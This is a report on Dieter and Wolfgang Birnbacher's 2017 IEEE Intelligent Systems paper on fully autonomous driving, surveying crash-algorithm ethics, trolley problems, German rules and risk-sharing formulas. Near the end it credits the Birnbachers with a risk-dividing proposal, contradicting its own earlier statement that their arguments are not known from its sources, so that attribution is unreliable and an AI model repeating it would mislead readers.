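# Dieter and Wolfgang Birnbacher's "Fully Autonomous Driving: Where Technology and Ethics Meet" (2017)

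## The paper, its authors and its place in the debate

"Fully Autonomous Driving: Where Technology and Ethics Meet" is a two-page article by the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and Wolfgang Birnbacher on the ethics of driverless cars. It appeared in 2017 in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, an artificial intelligence magazine published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. By then philosophers, lawyers and engineers had been arguing for some years about what a driverless car should do when it can no longer avoid a crash, and about who is responsible for the result.

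According to dblp, an online index of computer science, the Birnbachers' article opens the September/October issue (number 5) of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, volume 32, and fills pages 3 and 4. The index does not label the type of article, but it is probably an opening comment rather than a research article. The articles that follow it run from five to fourteen pages, and the pieces that start on page 3 in the year's other issues include an obituary of the AI researcher Adele Howe and a three-page item called "Multirobot Systems". No other title in the issue mentions vehicles or ethics. The other papers cover subjects such as image segmentation and a deep brain stimulator, which suggests a readership of engineers.

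Dieter and Wolfgang Birnbacher had already written on the subject in German. Schäffner (2024), in *Unfallalgorithmen*, a philosophical book on crash algorithms, lists their "Automatisiertes Fahren. Ethische Fragen an der Schnittstelle von Technik und Gesellschaft" ("Automated driving. Ethical questions at the interface of technology and society"), from the magazine *Information Philosophie*, 2016, number 4, pages 8 to 15. The titles are similar, and the English piece may well be a condensed version of the German one. It is unlikely to be a full translation, since it has two pages and the German article has eight.

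This report relies on the dblp entry for the 2017 paper, Schäffner's bibliography for the German article, and a government report for Dieter Birnbacher's part in the policy debate. None of these sources summarises the paper's argument, so the arguments below are those of the writers named with them and cannot be assumed to appear in the Birnbachers' two-page paper.

### The authors

Dieter Birnbacher, a professor at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, is among the better-known German defenders of utilitarianism, the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone affected equally. In his 1988 book *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* ("Responsibility for Future Generations"), he extends this equal consideration to people not yet born, which gives those who introduce a technology a moral reason to consider its distant effects. Schäffner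 also lists a 1996 essay of his on philosophical aspects of risk and safety.

The paper's position cannot be inferred from this background, because utilitarians can disagree about how autonomous cars should behave. One might want cars that always minimise casualties. Another might want cars that protect their passengers, on the ground that more people would then buy them and give up driving themselves, which could save more lives in total. Which policy is better on utilitarian grounds depends on facts about buyers and crash rates.

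Much less is on record about Wolfgang Birnbacher. The dblp entry lists him without an affiliation and does not show how he and Dieter Birnbacher divided the work.

In January 2017, between the German article and the English one, Dieter Birnbacher appeared before the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed to draw up ethical guidelines. Its fourteen members included a former constitutional judge as chair, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The commission held one separate meeting for outside experts, who each gave a short speech and took questions. Birnbacher and Peter Dabrock, then chairman of the German National Ethics Council, spoke on ethical issues that new technologies had raised in other settings. Another philosopher, Julian Nida-Rümelin of Munich,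 spoke on "dilemma situations", the subject closest to crash algorithms.

The report lists Birnbacher's topic but not what he said. It was published in June 2017, a few months before the article appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, and contains 20 rules, some of them on dilemmas. It is unclear from the dates whether the Birnbachers had seen the finished rules when they wrote the article.

### Why a car needs a rule before the crash

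Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. Up to level 2, a person drives with varying amounts of help. At level 3, the system drives but may require the person to take over. At level 4, as the Ethics Commission describes it, the driver can hand over the complete driving task on specified types of road, within a set speed range and in defined environments. At level 5, the vehicle can drive itself on all roads, at all speeds and in all environments. A fully autonomous vehicle drives without needing a person to take over, either within set conditions (level 4) or everywhere (level 5). The commission concentrated on these two levels but applies the term "autonomous vehicles" only to level 5.

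In 2017 the commission was reasoning about technology it did not yet consider commercially viable. Waymo now runs level 4 driverless taxis in several American cities. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most ethically, because from level 4 on, no human is ready to make the decision by reflex.

Even a very good computer may face such a decision, because driving at a reasonable speed carries some risk even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails, as Goodall (2014) argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 12 metres to stop. It will hit a child who steps out 8 metres ahead at roughly 29 km/h, however fast the computer reacts. The car could swerve, but there may be a cyclist on one side and a wall on the other. The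 crash is then unavoidable in the sense that matters for the debate, because every manoeuvre open to the car harms someone or risks doing so.

What the car does next depends on its software, which, in outline, tracks the objects around the car, predicts where they will move, generates possible paths and picks the one that scores best on criteria its makers have chosen. The crash algorithm is the part that determines how the car behaves when no path avoids a crash. It can be explicit, with a ranking of what to hit and what to spare, or implicit. A manufacturer that programs its cars always to brake in lane rather than swerve has not ranked victims, but it has still determined that the car will hit a person in the lane rather than one beside it. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self‐driving cars*, concludes that because these cars cannot be perfectly safe, someone has to program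 them for crashes. A maker could have the car always put its owner first, minimise harm or follow some other principle. Whether every car should have the same "ethics settings" is a further question.

Schäffner says that a car's software "decides" only in a metaphorical sense. She borrows a minimal definition of decision-making: receiving information about a situation, selecting a course of action and carrying it out. She rules out any suggestion that the machine deliberates as a person does. On that reading, the people who write, approve or buy the software make the moral choice.

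### A programmed choice and a driver's reflex

A driver who swerves away from a child and into a cyclist has perhaps a second to react, and though we may regret what happened, few would call it a policy. Writing from the perspective of constitutional law, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) observes in *Tod durch Algorithmus* that with autonomous driving, crash algorithms can for the first time regulate in advance how an accident unfolds in a dilemma. She then asks whether fundamental rights, above all human dignity, permit this.

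The most obvious difference is that engineers have months to decide, and can consult lawyers, test alternatives and look at crash statistics. They also choose for people they cannot identify, in situations they know only as types. Every car with the same software will behave the same way in the same circumstances, so while a human driver's panic is a single event, code that favours one sort of road user over another does so across a whole fleet.

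The philosopher Patrick Lin presses this last point in a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren* (2015). Code that directs a car to hit one kind of object rather than another looks to him very much like a targeting algorithm. If a car that must hit something is programmed to hit large vehicles, or Volvos, their owners carry an extra burden through no fault of their own, perhaps just because they cared about safety or needed room for a big family. The comparison seems right in that the choice is systematic. It works less well for intention, because a military planner wants the strike to succeed, while a car maker would much prefer that there were no collision.

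The difference is also legal. German criminal law treats whether an act was unlawful separately from whether the person who did it was to blame. The Ethics Commission explains in its eighth rule that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, in light of the special circumstances. The commission doubts that anyone can readily turn such judgements into general rules in advance, and so into code. This persuasively explains why the driver's excuse does not extend to the programmer, who did not have to decide in an emergency. But it leaves the manufacturer with a problem, because a car without an explicit rule for these cases will still do something when one occurs.

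### The trolley problem and the two families of theory

The central example in most of the discussion is the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced to moral philosophy in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Lin thinks autonomous vehicles could bring the problem into the real world, and notes that driverless trains already run in dozens of cities.

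Many people would divert the trolley, but far fewer would push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, even though this would also sacrifice one person to save five. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made this variant famous. A simple utilitarian would judge the two cases alike, unless the push had further bad effects. Deontological ethics, the view that duties or rights require or forbid some acts regardless of their overall consequences, can distinguish them. A deontologist might object that the push uses the man's body as a means of saving the others, while the person on the side track is only there by bad luck. Some deontologists would not divert the trolley either, because they think killing one person is worse than letting five die.

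*IEEE Intelligent Systems* had already covered both utilitarian and deontological ethics when, in 2017, it published this paper co-written by a utilitarian philosopher. In 2006 it ran Christopher Grau's "There Is No 'I' in 'Robot'", on robots and utilitarianism, and Thomas Powers's "Prospects for a Kantian Machine", on Kant's ethics, the best-known deontological theory.

People disagree about how well the trolley problem applies to cars. The person at the switch knows exactly who will die on each track, while a car has only estimates, some of them poor. The Ethics Commission conceded that no system then available could assess the effects of an accident as reliably as the textbook cases assume. The person at the switch also decides on the spot, whereas the programmer decides in advance. Still, the example has persisted. Hölzer, of the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg University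 of Technology, wrote in December 2025 that the literature still concentrates on crash scenarios in which a vehicle must distribute unavoidable harm. He also cites a 2023 review by Franziska Poszler and colleagues that dates the first publication of this kind to 2014, which would place the Birnbachers' German article two years into the debate and the English one three.

### Who cites the paper

The reference lists of three closely related works give some idea of the paper's reception. The Ethics Commission's bibliography contains nothing by either Birnbacher, though it lists three papers that Nida-Rümelin wrote with Alexander Hevelke. The commission's June 2017 report was too early to cite the English paper, but the German article was already out. The commission may have felt no need to cite Dieter Birnbacher because it had heard him in person.

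The only clear citation is in Schäffner's book, which began as a doctoral thesis in Munich, and it is to the German article. Her bibliography omits the English paper, although it lists other pieces from *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, including Grau's. The bibliography entry alone does not show which claim she takes from the Birnbachers, or whether she discusses it.

The third work, *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and colleagues, proposes a formula for distributing risk among road users. One of its authors, Christoph Lütge, sat on the commission that heard Birnbacher. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* does not list the 2017 paper among its references either.

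Of the three reference lists, one includes the German article and none includes the English one. Three lists are far too few to show whether the paper was influential or neglected, and Schäffner, writing in German, may have preferred the longer version.

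## How a car should be programmed for an unavoidable crash

Whatever rule the Birnbachers favoured, a simple case shows the choices behind any crash algorithm. A driverless car is carrying one passenger when five pedestrians step into its lane, too close for it to stop. It can brake in lane and kill all five, swerve left into a wall and kill the passenger, or swerve right and kill a single bystander on the pavement. For now, we can treat these outcomes as certain.

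Many proposals use one or more of three rules: minimise deaths, protect the passenger, and never redirect harm onto a bystander. Each rule allows two of the manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Who dies | Minimise deaths | Protect the passenger | Never redirect harm onto a bystander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake in lane | Five pedestrians | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hit the wall | The passenger | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
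| Hit the bystander | One bystander | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

No single rule settles what the car should do, and no manoeuvre can minimise deaths, protect the passenger and avoid redirecting harm to a bystander. A maker who wants to minimise deaths and spare bystanders will program the car to hit the wall. One who wants to minimise deaths and protect the passenger will program it to kill the bystander. One who wants to protect the passenger and never redirect harm will program it to run into the five.

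A utilitarian who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer hitting the wall to hitting the bystander. Indirect effects might break the tie, but they conflict. The concern about sales favours protecting the passenger, but cars that swerve onto pavements may make people afraid to walk, which favours protecting the bystander. A deontologist has a more direct reason to choose the wall, since the passenger chose to travel by car and the bystander had no say in the trip.

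### Swerving and staying on course

People often argue for braking in lane on the grounds that a car that swerves kills someone, while a car that stays on course only lets people die. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, returns to Philippa Foot's version of this idea, which holds that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. A judge who has an innocent person executed to prevent a riot breaks a strict duty to fulfil a weaker one. The driver of a runaway trolley will kill someone on either track, so two strict duties conflict and the driver may choose the lesser harm.

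A driverless car seems much closer to that driver than to a passer-by at a switch. Its makers designed it to drive and its owner sent it out, so if it runs into the five pedestrians, it has killed them. Whoever programmed it to brake in lane cannot claim that they only failed to rescue the five. Foot's distinction therefore gives little support to staying on course.

Judith Jarvis Thomson offers a better argument for sparing the bystander. She had long accepted that a passer-by may divert the trolley, but changed her mind in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), where the passer-by can also turn the trolley onto themselves. She argues that someone who would not sacrifice themselves may not sacrifice a stranger instead. The passenger is in a similar position, since the car could hit the wall. Passengers who would refuse to let it do so can hardly ask it to hit the bystander for them. This is a strong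 objection to combining passenger protection with minimising deaths. It does not show that the car should brake in lane, because Thomson's passer-by, by doing nothing, would only be letting five people die.

In *Tun und Unterlassen* ("Acting and Omitting"), a 1995 book on general moral philosophy, Dieter Birnbacher argues that it makes no moral difference in itself whether someone causes harm by acting or by omitting to act. He argues that we usually judge the two differently because they also differ in other ways, such as the person's intentions or the likelihood of harm. In the car case these other factors are equal, because the same engineers write the code for each manoeuvre with the same time to think, and the outcomes are assumed to be certain. On this view, only the consequences are left to compare, and braking in lane has the worst ones. The book still allows a utilitarian to support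 a fixed rule against swerving onto pavements if such a rule has better effects overall.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* Hölzer reviews, adapt the footbridge case to driverless cars. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a microcar with one person inside into its path. They consider this wrong but would allow a car to swerve away from a larger group. Hitting the bystander in our case is not a means of saving anyone, because the five would be just as safe if the pavement were empty, so the objection to the footbridge push does not apply. Paulo and Kirchmair concede that no explanation of these judgements has convinced many philosophers.

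### Whether trolley cases mislead

The case so far is a trolley problem with three options instead of two, and many people think such cases are a poor guide to real crashes. A real car can only estimate who will be hurt, and it has far more than three options because it can combine braking with any amount of steering.

Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* bases this objection on the mathematics of the software, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The car's exact situation is always uncertain, so the software assigns probabilities to the possibilities, updates them as sensor readings come in, and repeatedly picks the action with the highest expected value. Designers have to decide what to value and how much, for instance how to trade a smoother ride against more room for a cyclist. Those values affect every trip, and the Brookings piece treats such choices as far more important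 morally than the trolley problem.

Others object that such cases are too rare to matter. The usual answer is that rare events will still happen when millions of cars drive billions of miles a year. It appears in *All things equal*, a 2025 study of the views of autonomous-vehicle experts.

Geoff Keeling gives a more philosophical reply in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He rejects several arguments for dismissing trolley cases, including that they are rare and that they differ morally from real crashes. He argues that trolley cases help us work out which features of a situation matter morally, and that they don't have to predict what will happen on the road to do this. Patrick Lin makes a similar point in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* with the example of researchers who send spiders into space to see how microgravity affects their webs,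 which is a reasonable experiment even though no spiders live there.

This reply works for principles. Suppose each death in our case is only 60% likely. We still need to know whether exposing the bystander is worse than exposing the passenger, and the simple version helps with that question. But we cannot use it to decide how small a risk to the bystander would be acceptable, or how to weigh a broken leg against a small chance of death. Hölzer raises this objection against Paulo and Kirchmair, who defend trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind" but also want to advise regulators. He points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount people. A rule that depends on such facts is of little use to an engineer, even if it is sound in theory. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*,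 Nyholm (2023) still treats the value of the comparison as disputed.

### One setting for every car, or a choice for owners

Even if philosophers agreed on the best rule, someone would have to decide whether it binds everyone. If manufacturers decided, they could favour the passenger, who is their customer. According to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, a Mercedes-Benz manager reportedly said that the company would put its passengers' safety above all else. Mercedes-Benz later said that the press had misquoted the manager and that the company was not entitled to weigh the value of human life.

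Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor would leave the decision to the people in the car. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017) they imagine a control with settings that range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The passenger would choose a setting, and the manufacturer would only have to make sure the car followed it. This respects moral disagreement and places the burden of the choice on someone who benefits from the trip. The obvious difficulty is that pedestrians would have no say in the setting.

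Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend a mandatory setting in *Autonomous Cars* (2017). They argue that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so. Without the bystander, the crash involves six people. If each is equally likely to be the passenger or any of the five pedestrians, each has a five in six chance of dying when every car protects its passenger, and a one in six chance when every car hits the wall. But my own car's setting affects my survival only when I am inside it, and then the selfish setting saves my life. So everyone has a reason to choose the selfish setting, whatever the others do.

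The argument is strong if people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians. It is weaker for someone who drives everywhere and hardly ever walks, since that person may be safer if all cars put their occupants first. It also assumes that people will still buy the cars once the state has chosen the setting.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan tested that assumption in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), which reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants did not want to buy such a car. When asked how likely they were to buy a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 100, people gave a median answer of 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

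The gap matters because most of the safety benefit of driverless cars would come from avoiding ordinary crashes. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a study of attitudes in the UK and Japan, cites an estimate that replacing all human-driven cars could in theory save 30,000 lives a year in the United States. If that is roughly right, a mandatory setting that delayed the switch to driverless cars by a few years might easily cause more deaths than it prevented. I would not rely much on the exact survey numbers, though.

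The participants answered questions in 2015 about a product that almost none of them had used, and buyers may care less about rare dilemmas once the cars are familiar.

### How the answer changes with one's place in the crash

Bonnefon and his colleagues mainly took the passenger's perspective. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), Mayer, Bell and Buchner, three psychologists at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, also asked people to imagine being the pedestrian. They randomly assigned each participant to the role of passenger, pedestrian or uninvolved observer. Participants saw sketches of a car on a single-lane road with an obstacle and one or more pedestrians ahead, and had up to 15 seconds to choose whether the car should sacrifice the passenger or the pedestrians.

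In the first experiment, 325 people, mostly young and recruited around the university, judged cases with one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians. A second experiment repeated this with 365 members of an online panel, whose average age was 49. In both experiments, people in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the passenger role were the least willing. Support for sacrificing the passenger rose in every role as the number of pedestrians grew, but people in the passenger role remained less willing than those in the pedestrian role, even when there were ten pedestrians.

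Two further experiments, with 312 and 388 participants, put up to ten passengers in the car and one pedestrian on the road. Participants' preferences shifted towards sacrificing the pedestrian, including among those in the pedestrian role. When the car held only one passenger, most participants favoured saving the pedestrian, although those in the passenger role in the online panel did not.

People might say they would sacrifice themselves because it sounds good. To check this, Mayer and colleagues gave 1,380 people in the pedestrian role a single case with five passengers. One group answered directly whether the car should sacrifice the passengers to save the pedestrian. The others saw that statement alongside one saying they were born in November or December, and reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. This hid each person's view but let the researchers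 estimate the share who wanted the car to save them. If π is that share and p is the share born in November or December, the expected share answering "both or neither" is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). Using German birth statistics, which put p at about 15.8%, the researchers estimated π at 40.1%, against 41.0% with the direct question. About 60% therefore seem to accept their own death in this hypothetical case, and there is no sign that they were just trying to look good.

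In *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Mayer (2022) found that participants judged the same manoeuvre with the same consequences more harshly when a driverless car carried it out than when a human driver did. The difference shrank when Mayer made the car seem more human. Makers therefore cannot assume that the public will forgive a driverless car for everything it would forgive a human driver.

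Participants in these experiments had only two options, and the scenarios included no bystander on the pavement. We can learn a good deal from them about how people weigh their own lives against others', but not whether people would accept the third manoeuvre in our case, or how many participants would have refused to choose if allowed.

### The German rules

The German ethics code of 2017 is stricter than the views of most of these participants. In rule 8, the commission doubts that anyone can turn choices between lives into code. Rule 9 bans any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and any offsetting of victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. The code also forbids people involved in creating a mobility risk from sacrificing those who are not involved.

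The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The commission reconciles them by arguing that, before anyone knows who the victims will be, a policy that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. Mayer and colleagues mention an experiment by Karen Huang and others that fits this reasoning. Participants were more likely to choose the utilitarian option in a dilemma if they had first considered another dilemma without knowing which of the affected people they would be.

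Rule 9 clearly protects the bystander in our case. Mayer and colleagues take its last sentence to mean that a car must not sacrifice pedestrians to save its passengers. On that reading, the car may not hit the five to save its passenger either, so it must hit the wall. The commission did not draw this conclusion, and its doubts in rule 8 suggest that it would have been reluctant to make the conclusion a fixed instruction.

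Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving contains a shorter list. According to Hölzer, it requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at stake on both sides, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. The list keeps rule 9's ban on discrimination, but it has no ban on offsetting victims, no special protection for the uninvolved, and no rule for choosing between the passenger and the bystander. Since the size of a group is not obviously a personal characteristic, the duty to reduce harm seems to favour letting one person die rather than five.

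Paulo and Kirchmair want regulators to combine moral theory with public opinion, and to decide by human rights where the result is unclear. They use age as an example. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected 40 million responses, saving the young was among the strongest preferences. But in a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 61.1% of people chose equal treatment when given that option. Moral theories also disagree about age, so Paulo and Kirchmair turn to the right to equality, which rules out using age, as it does in the German act.

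They regard the preference for saving the larger group as much firmer, and cite Bigman and Gray's finding that 81.6% held it even when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks they reversed the figures, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If so, much of the apparent support for minimising deaths may come from surveys that force people to choose whom to save, as the Düsseldorf experiments did.

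Hölzer proposes that cars should brake by default. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. He draws on R157, a United Nations regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems, which allows a car to swerve only if three conditions hold. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users, it must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and it must not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. In our case, swerving into the wall would fail the first condition and swerving into the bystander would fail the second, so the car would brake and kill the five.

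That is hard to accept when the outcomes are certain. Hölzer replies that such dilemmas would mostly arise because someone broke the traffic rules, and that it is ethically questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of the people who caused the danger. This is somewhat persuasive if the five ran across on a red light, but not if they were on a crossing and the car's brakes were faulty. His better reply is that a real car cannot predict what will happen once it leaves its lane, where it may lose grip, roll over or hit someone its sensors missed. Braking at least reduces the speed of any collision. But this argument depends on the limits of current technology, and Hölzer recommends braking only until engineers can manage the uncertainty. As cars get better at predicting the results of a swerve, it will become harder to justify a rule that lets five people die when swerving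 would have killed one.

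## How risk and responsibility should be shared

On every trip, a driverless car's software exposes some people to more danger than others, even though few trips will force a choice between hitting a wall, a bystander or five pedestrians. When someone is harmed, someone must bear responsibility. The arguments below again come from other writers, not the Birnbachers.

### Risk on an ordinary trip

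Suppose a driverless car is travelling between a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, discuss this case from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Keeping closer to the truck makes the cyclist safer and the passenger less safe, because a collision with a truck mostly damages the car. Keeping closer to the cyclist has the opposite effect. The car has to drive somewhere in the lane, so its software distributes risk even if no one thought about it.

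Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. In an invented example, severity runs from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (dead). In the middle of the lane, the car has a 2 in a million chance of hitting the cyclist, who would suffer harm of 0.8, and a 1 in a million chance of hitting the truck, which would cause the passenger harm of 0.4. The cyclist's risk is 1.6 millionths and the passenger's is 0.4 millionths. If the car moves a little towards the truck, its chance of hitting the cyclist falls to 1 in a million and its chance of hitting the truck rises to 3 in a million. The cyclist's risk falls to 0.8 millionths and the passenger's rises to 1.2 millionths. The total is 2 millionths in both positions, so an engineer who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer either.

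Car makers' commercial reason to favour the passenger also applies to lane position. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car could position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, doubts that firms will respect ethical limits on this if doing so costs them money, since they typically base their decisions on what customers want. That is usually harmless, but here protecting the customer can increase the risk to people who are not customers.

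The European Union set a precedent for stopping this when it banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they made collisions worse for pedestrians and cyclists. A tendency to pass cyclists 20 centimetres closer would be harder for an inspector to detect than a bull bar, because it would only show up in a lot of driving data.

The German ethics code gives cyclists less protection than one might expect. Under the code, driverless cars can be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If human drivers in a city killed 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and driverless cars would kill 10 occupants and 30 cyclists, total deaths would fall from 100 to 40. The cars would pass the test even though cycling had become more dangerous. The code also gives better safety "for all road users" as the main purpose of automation, which counts against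 such a result, but it includes no test for whether this aim is met.

### A formula for sharing risk

Geisslinger and colleagues propose a way to account for the distribution of risk when planning the car's path. For each possible path, the software estimates every affected person's risk as R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause.

The probability reflects uncertainty from noisy sensors, possible misclassification of objects and imperfect predictions of where others will go. A path close to a parked van gets a slightly higher p because someone may step out from behind it. The harm estimate relies mainly on kinetic energy, which the software can calculate from the masses, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. The software cannot determine how many people are in another vehicle or whether they are wearing seat belts. The researchers reject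 putting a price on lives, and they also reject counting expected years of life, because that would systematically favour the young.

They then take three principles from the ethics of risk and turn each into a cost, J, which the car should keep low:

- Lowest total risk, which they call the Bayesian principle. The cost J_B is the sum of everyone's risks.
- Equality. The cost J_E is the sum of the differences in risk between every pair of people.
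- Protection of the worst-off, or maximin. The cost J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer.

Equality, maximin and minimising total risk each have absurd results when used alone. A car programmed only for equality would kill two people for certain rather than expose one of them to a 1% chance of a trivial injury. Maximin ignores probability, so a car that followed it would inflict harm of 0.99, on a scale where death is 1, on an entire crowd to avoid a 1% chance of one death. Minimising total risk is less obviously absurd, but it allows one person to carry almost all the risk.

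The researchers therefore combine them as J = (w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M) γᵗ. The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The factor γ, which is at most 1, makes risks count less the further ahead in time they are, since the car can usually still avoid a danger five seconds away but perhaps not one that is half a second away.

One of their examples shows why the extra principles matter. The car must hit either one person, who will certainly die (a harm of 1), or five people, who will each certainly suffer injuries with a harm of 0.2.

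| Cost | Hit the one | Hit the five | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk (J_B) | 1 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | Tie |
| Inequality (J_E) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | Hit the five |
| Greatest harm (J_M) | 1 | 0.2 | Hit the five |

The inequality figures come from comparing the one person with each of the five, since the five do not differ from each other. Because the totals are equal, any positive weight on equality or on the worst-off makes the car hit the five.

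That seems right, but the example depends on a tie. If each injury had a harm of 0.3, the total harm would be 1.5 for hitting the five and 1 for hitting the one, so the principles would conflict. With equal weights, the combined penalties are 3.3 for hitting the five and 7 for hitting the one, so the car still hits the five. It would hit the one only if w_B were greater than 7w_E + 1.4w_M. Most of the moral disagreement is therefore about the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research. They suggest surveys could supply weights for personal settings, which law and ethics could then help turn into a mandatory setting.

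The harm scale also contains a moral judgement. Geisslinger and colleagues think they can avoid comparing a lifelong disability with a death, because a car cannot predict injuries that precisely. But software that adds up harms across people has to treat some number of injuries as equal to a death. Physics can help estimate how badly a collision will injure someone, but it cannot determine how many injuries equal a death.

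The equality cost has a stranger problem, which is that a person in no danger can change the result. In the standard trolley case, with one death or five, J_E is 5 either way, and the researchers report a tie. But their definition also compares the car's own risk. If we add one passenger who is safe in both cases, J_E becomes 6 for killing the one and 10 for killing the five. It is hard to see why that passenger should break the tie.

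In practice, the car's risk estimates are also biased towards the passenger, because it can estimate its own risk of hitting anything nearby but can estimate other people's risk only from collisions with itself. If a cyclist is in danger from three other cars, the software will underestimate the cyclist's risk. The Birnbachers suggest dividing the car's own risk by the number of possible collisions it has considered, but they leave the rest of the problem open.

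In a later article, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp use five principles, adding responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk to the original three. According to a Presseportal press release, they classified road users by the risk they pose to others, so that a truck counts differently from a bicycle. In simulation, a selfish planner exposed cyclists and other vulnerable people to more risk than theirs did, according to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI). The choice of algorithm can therefore affect how much risk vulnerable people face, though a simulation cannot establish how large the effect would be in real traffic.

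### Whether people accept risk for others

A rule that moves risk onto passengers may fail if passengers refuse it. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested this with a survey in Germany. Participants saw a driverless car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the middle position made a collision least likely. Moving the car toward one road user increased the chance of hitting that road user by more than it reduced the chance of hitting the other.

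Each participant saw one of 29 versions. The neighbouring cars held between one and five people, a cyclist sometimes replaced the car on the right, and some participants had to imagine riding in the yellow car. Of 4,104 participants, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly, and Krügel and Uhl analysed only their answers.

On average, people moved the car away from the fuller vehicle and towards the emptier one, accepting a higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. The shifts were modest. Each time the ratio of passengers went up a level, participants gave the fuller car about two more of the 99 steps of space (2.33 when the driverless car was empty and 2.03 when they imagined sitting in it). These two figures are surprisingly similar, because participants who imagined being in the car were raising their own chance of dying.

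They seem to have understood this. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 of them to put the car where a crash was least likely, and on average they put it almost exactly in the middle. When another 57 chose between two pictures, 50 picked the safer position.

Bonnefon and colleagues found a gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. Krügel and Uhl think this gap may be smaller when the outcome is a risk instead of a certain death. That is plausible, since a person may enter a burning building to save a child if they expect to come out alive. But Krügel and Uhl asked participants only where the car *should* drive, not which car they would buy. They also excluded more than half of their participants, so the rest may not be typical of Germans.

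Cyclists received slightly more room than people in cars. With one person on each side, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable (p = 0.088), but it became clear when the car on the left held four or five people. Every crash in the survey was fatal, so the cyclist's lack of protection does not explain the extra room. Krügel and Uhl suggest it may be justified because a cyclist imposes less risk on everyone else.

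### Whether those who create a danger should bear more of it

Antti Kauppinen bases his argument on that idea in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020). Someone who voluntarily does something that foreseeably endangers others, despite having a reasonable alternative, has a weaker claim to protection if harm results. Kauppinen thinks that choosing to travel in a driverless car usually meets these conditions to some degree. He concludes that, other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to its users, even where this does not minimise harm.

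Responsibility for creating a risk is a better reason to protect bystanders than equality is. An equal split of risk between a passenger and a pedestrian seems fair only if we ignore that the passenger brought a car weighing a tonne and a half. The same reasoning can count against pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues find it reasonable to assign more risk to a person who crosses on a red light, although their 2021 formula has no term for this.

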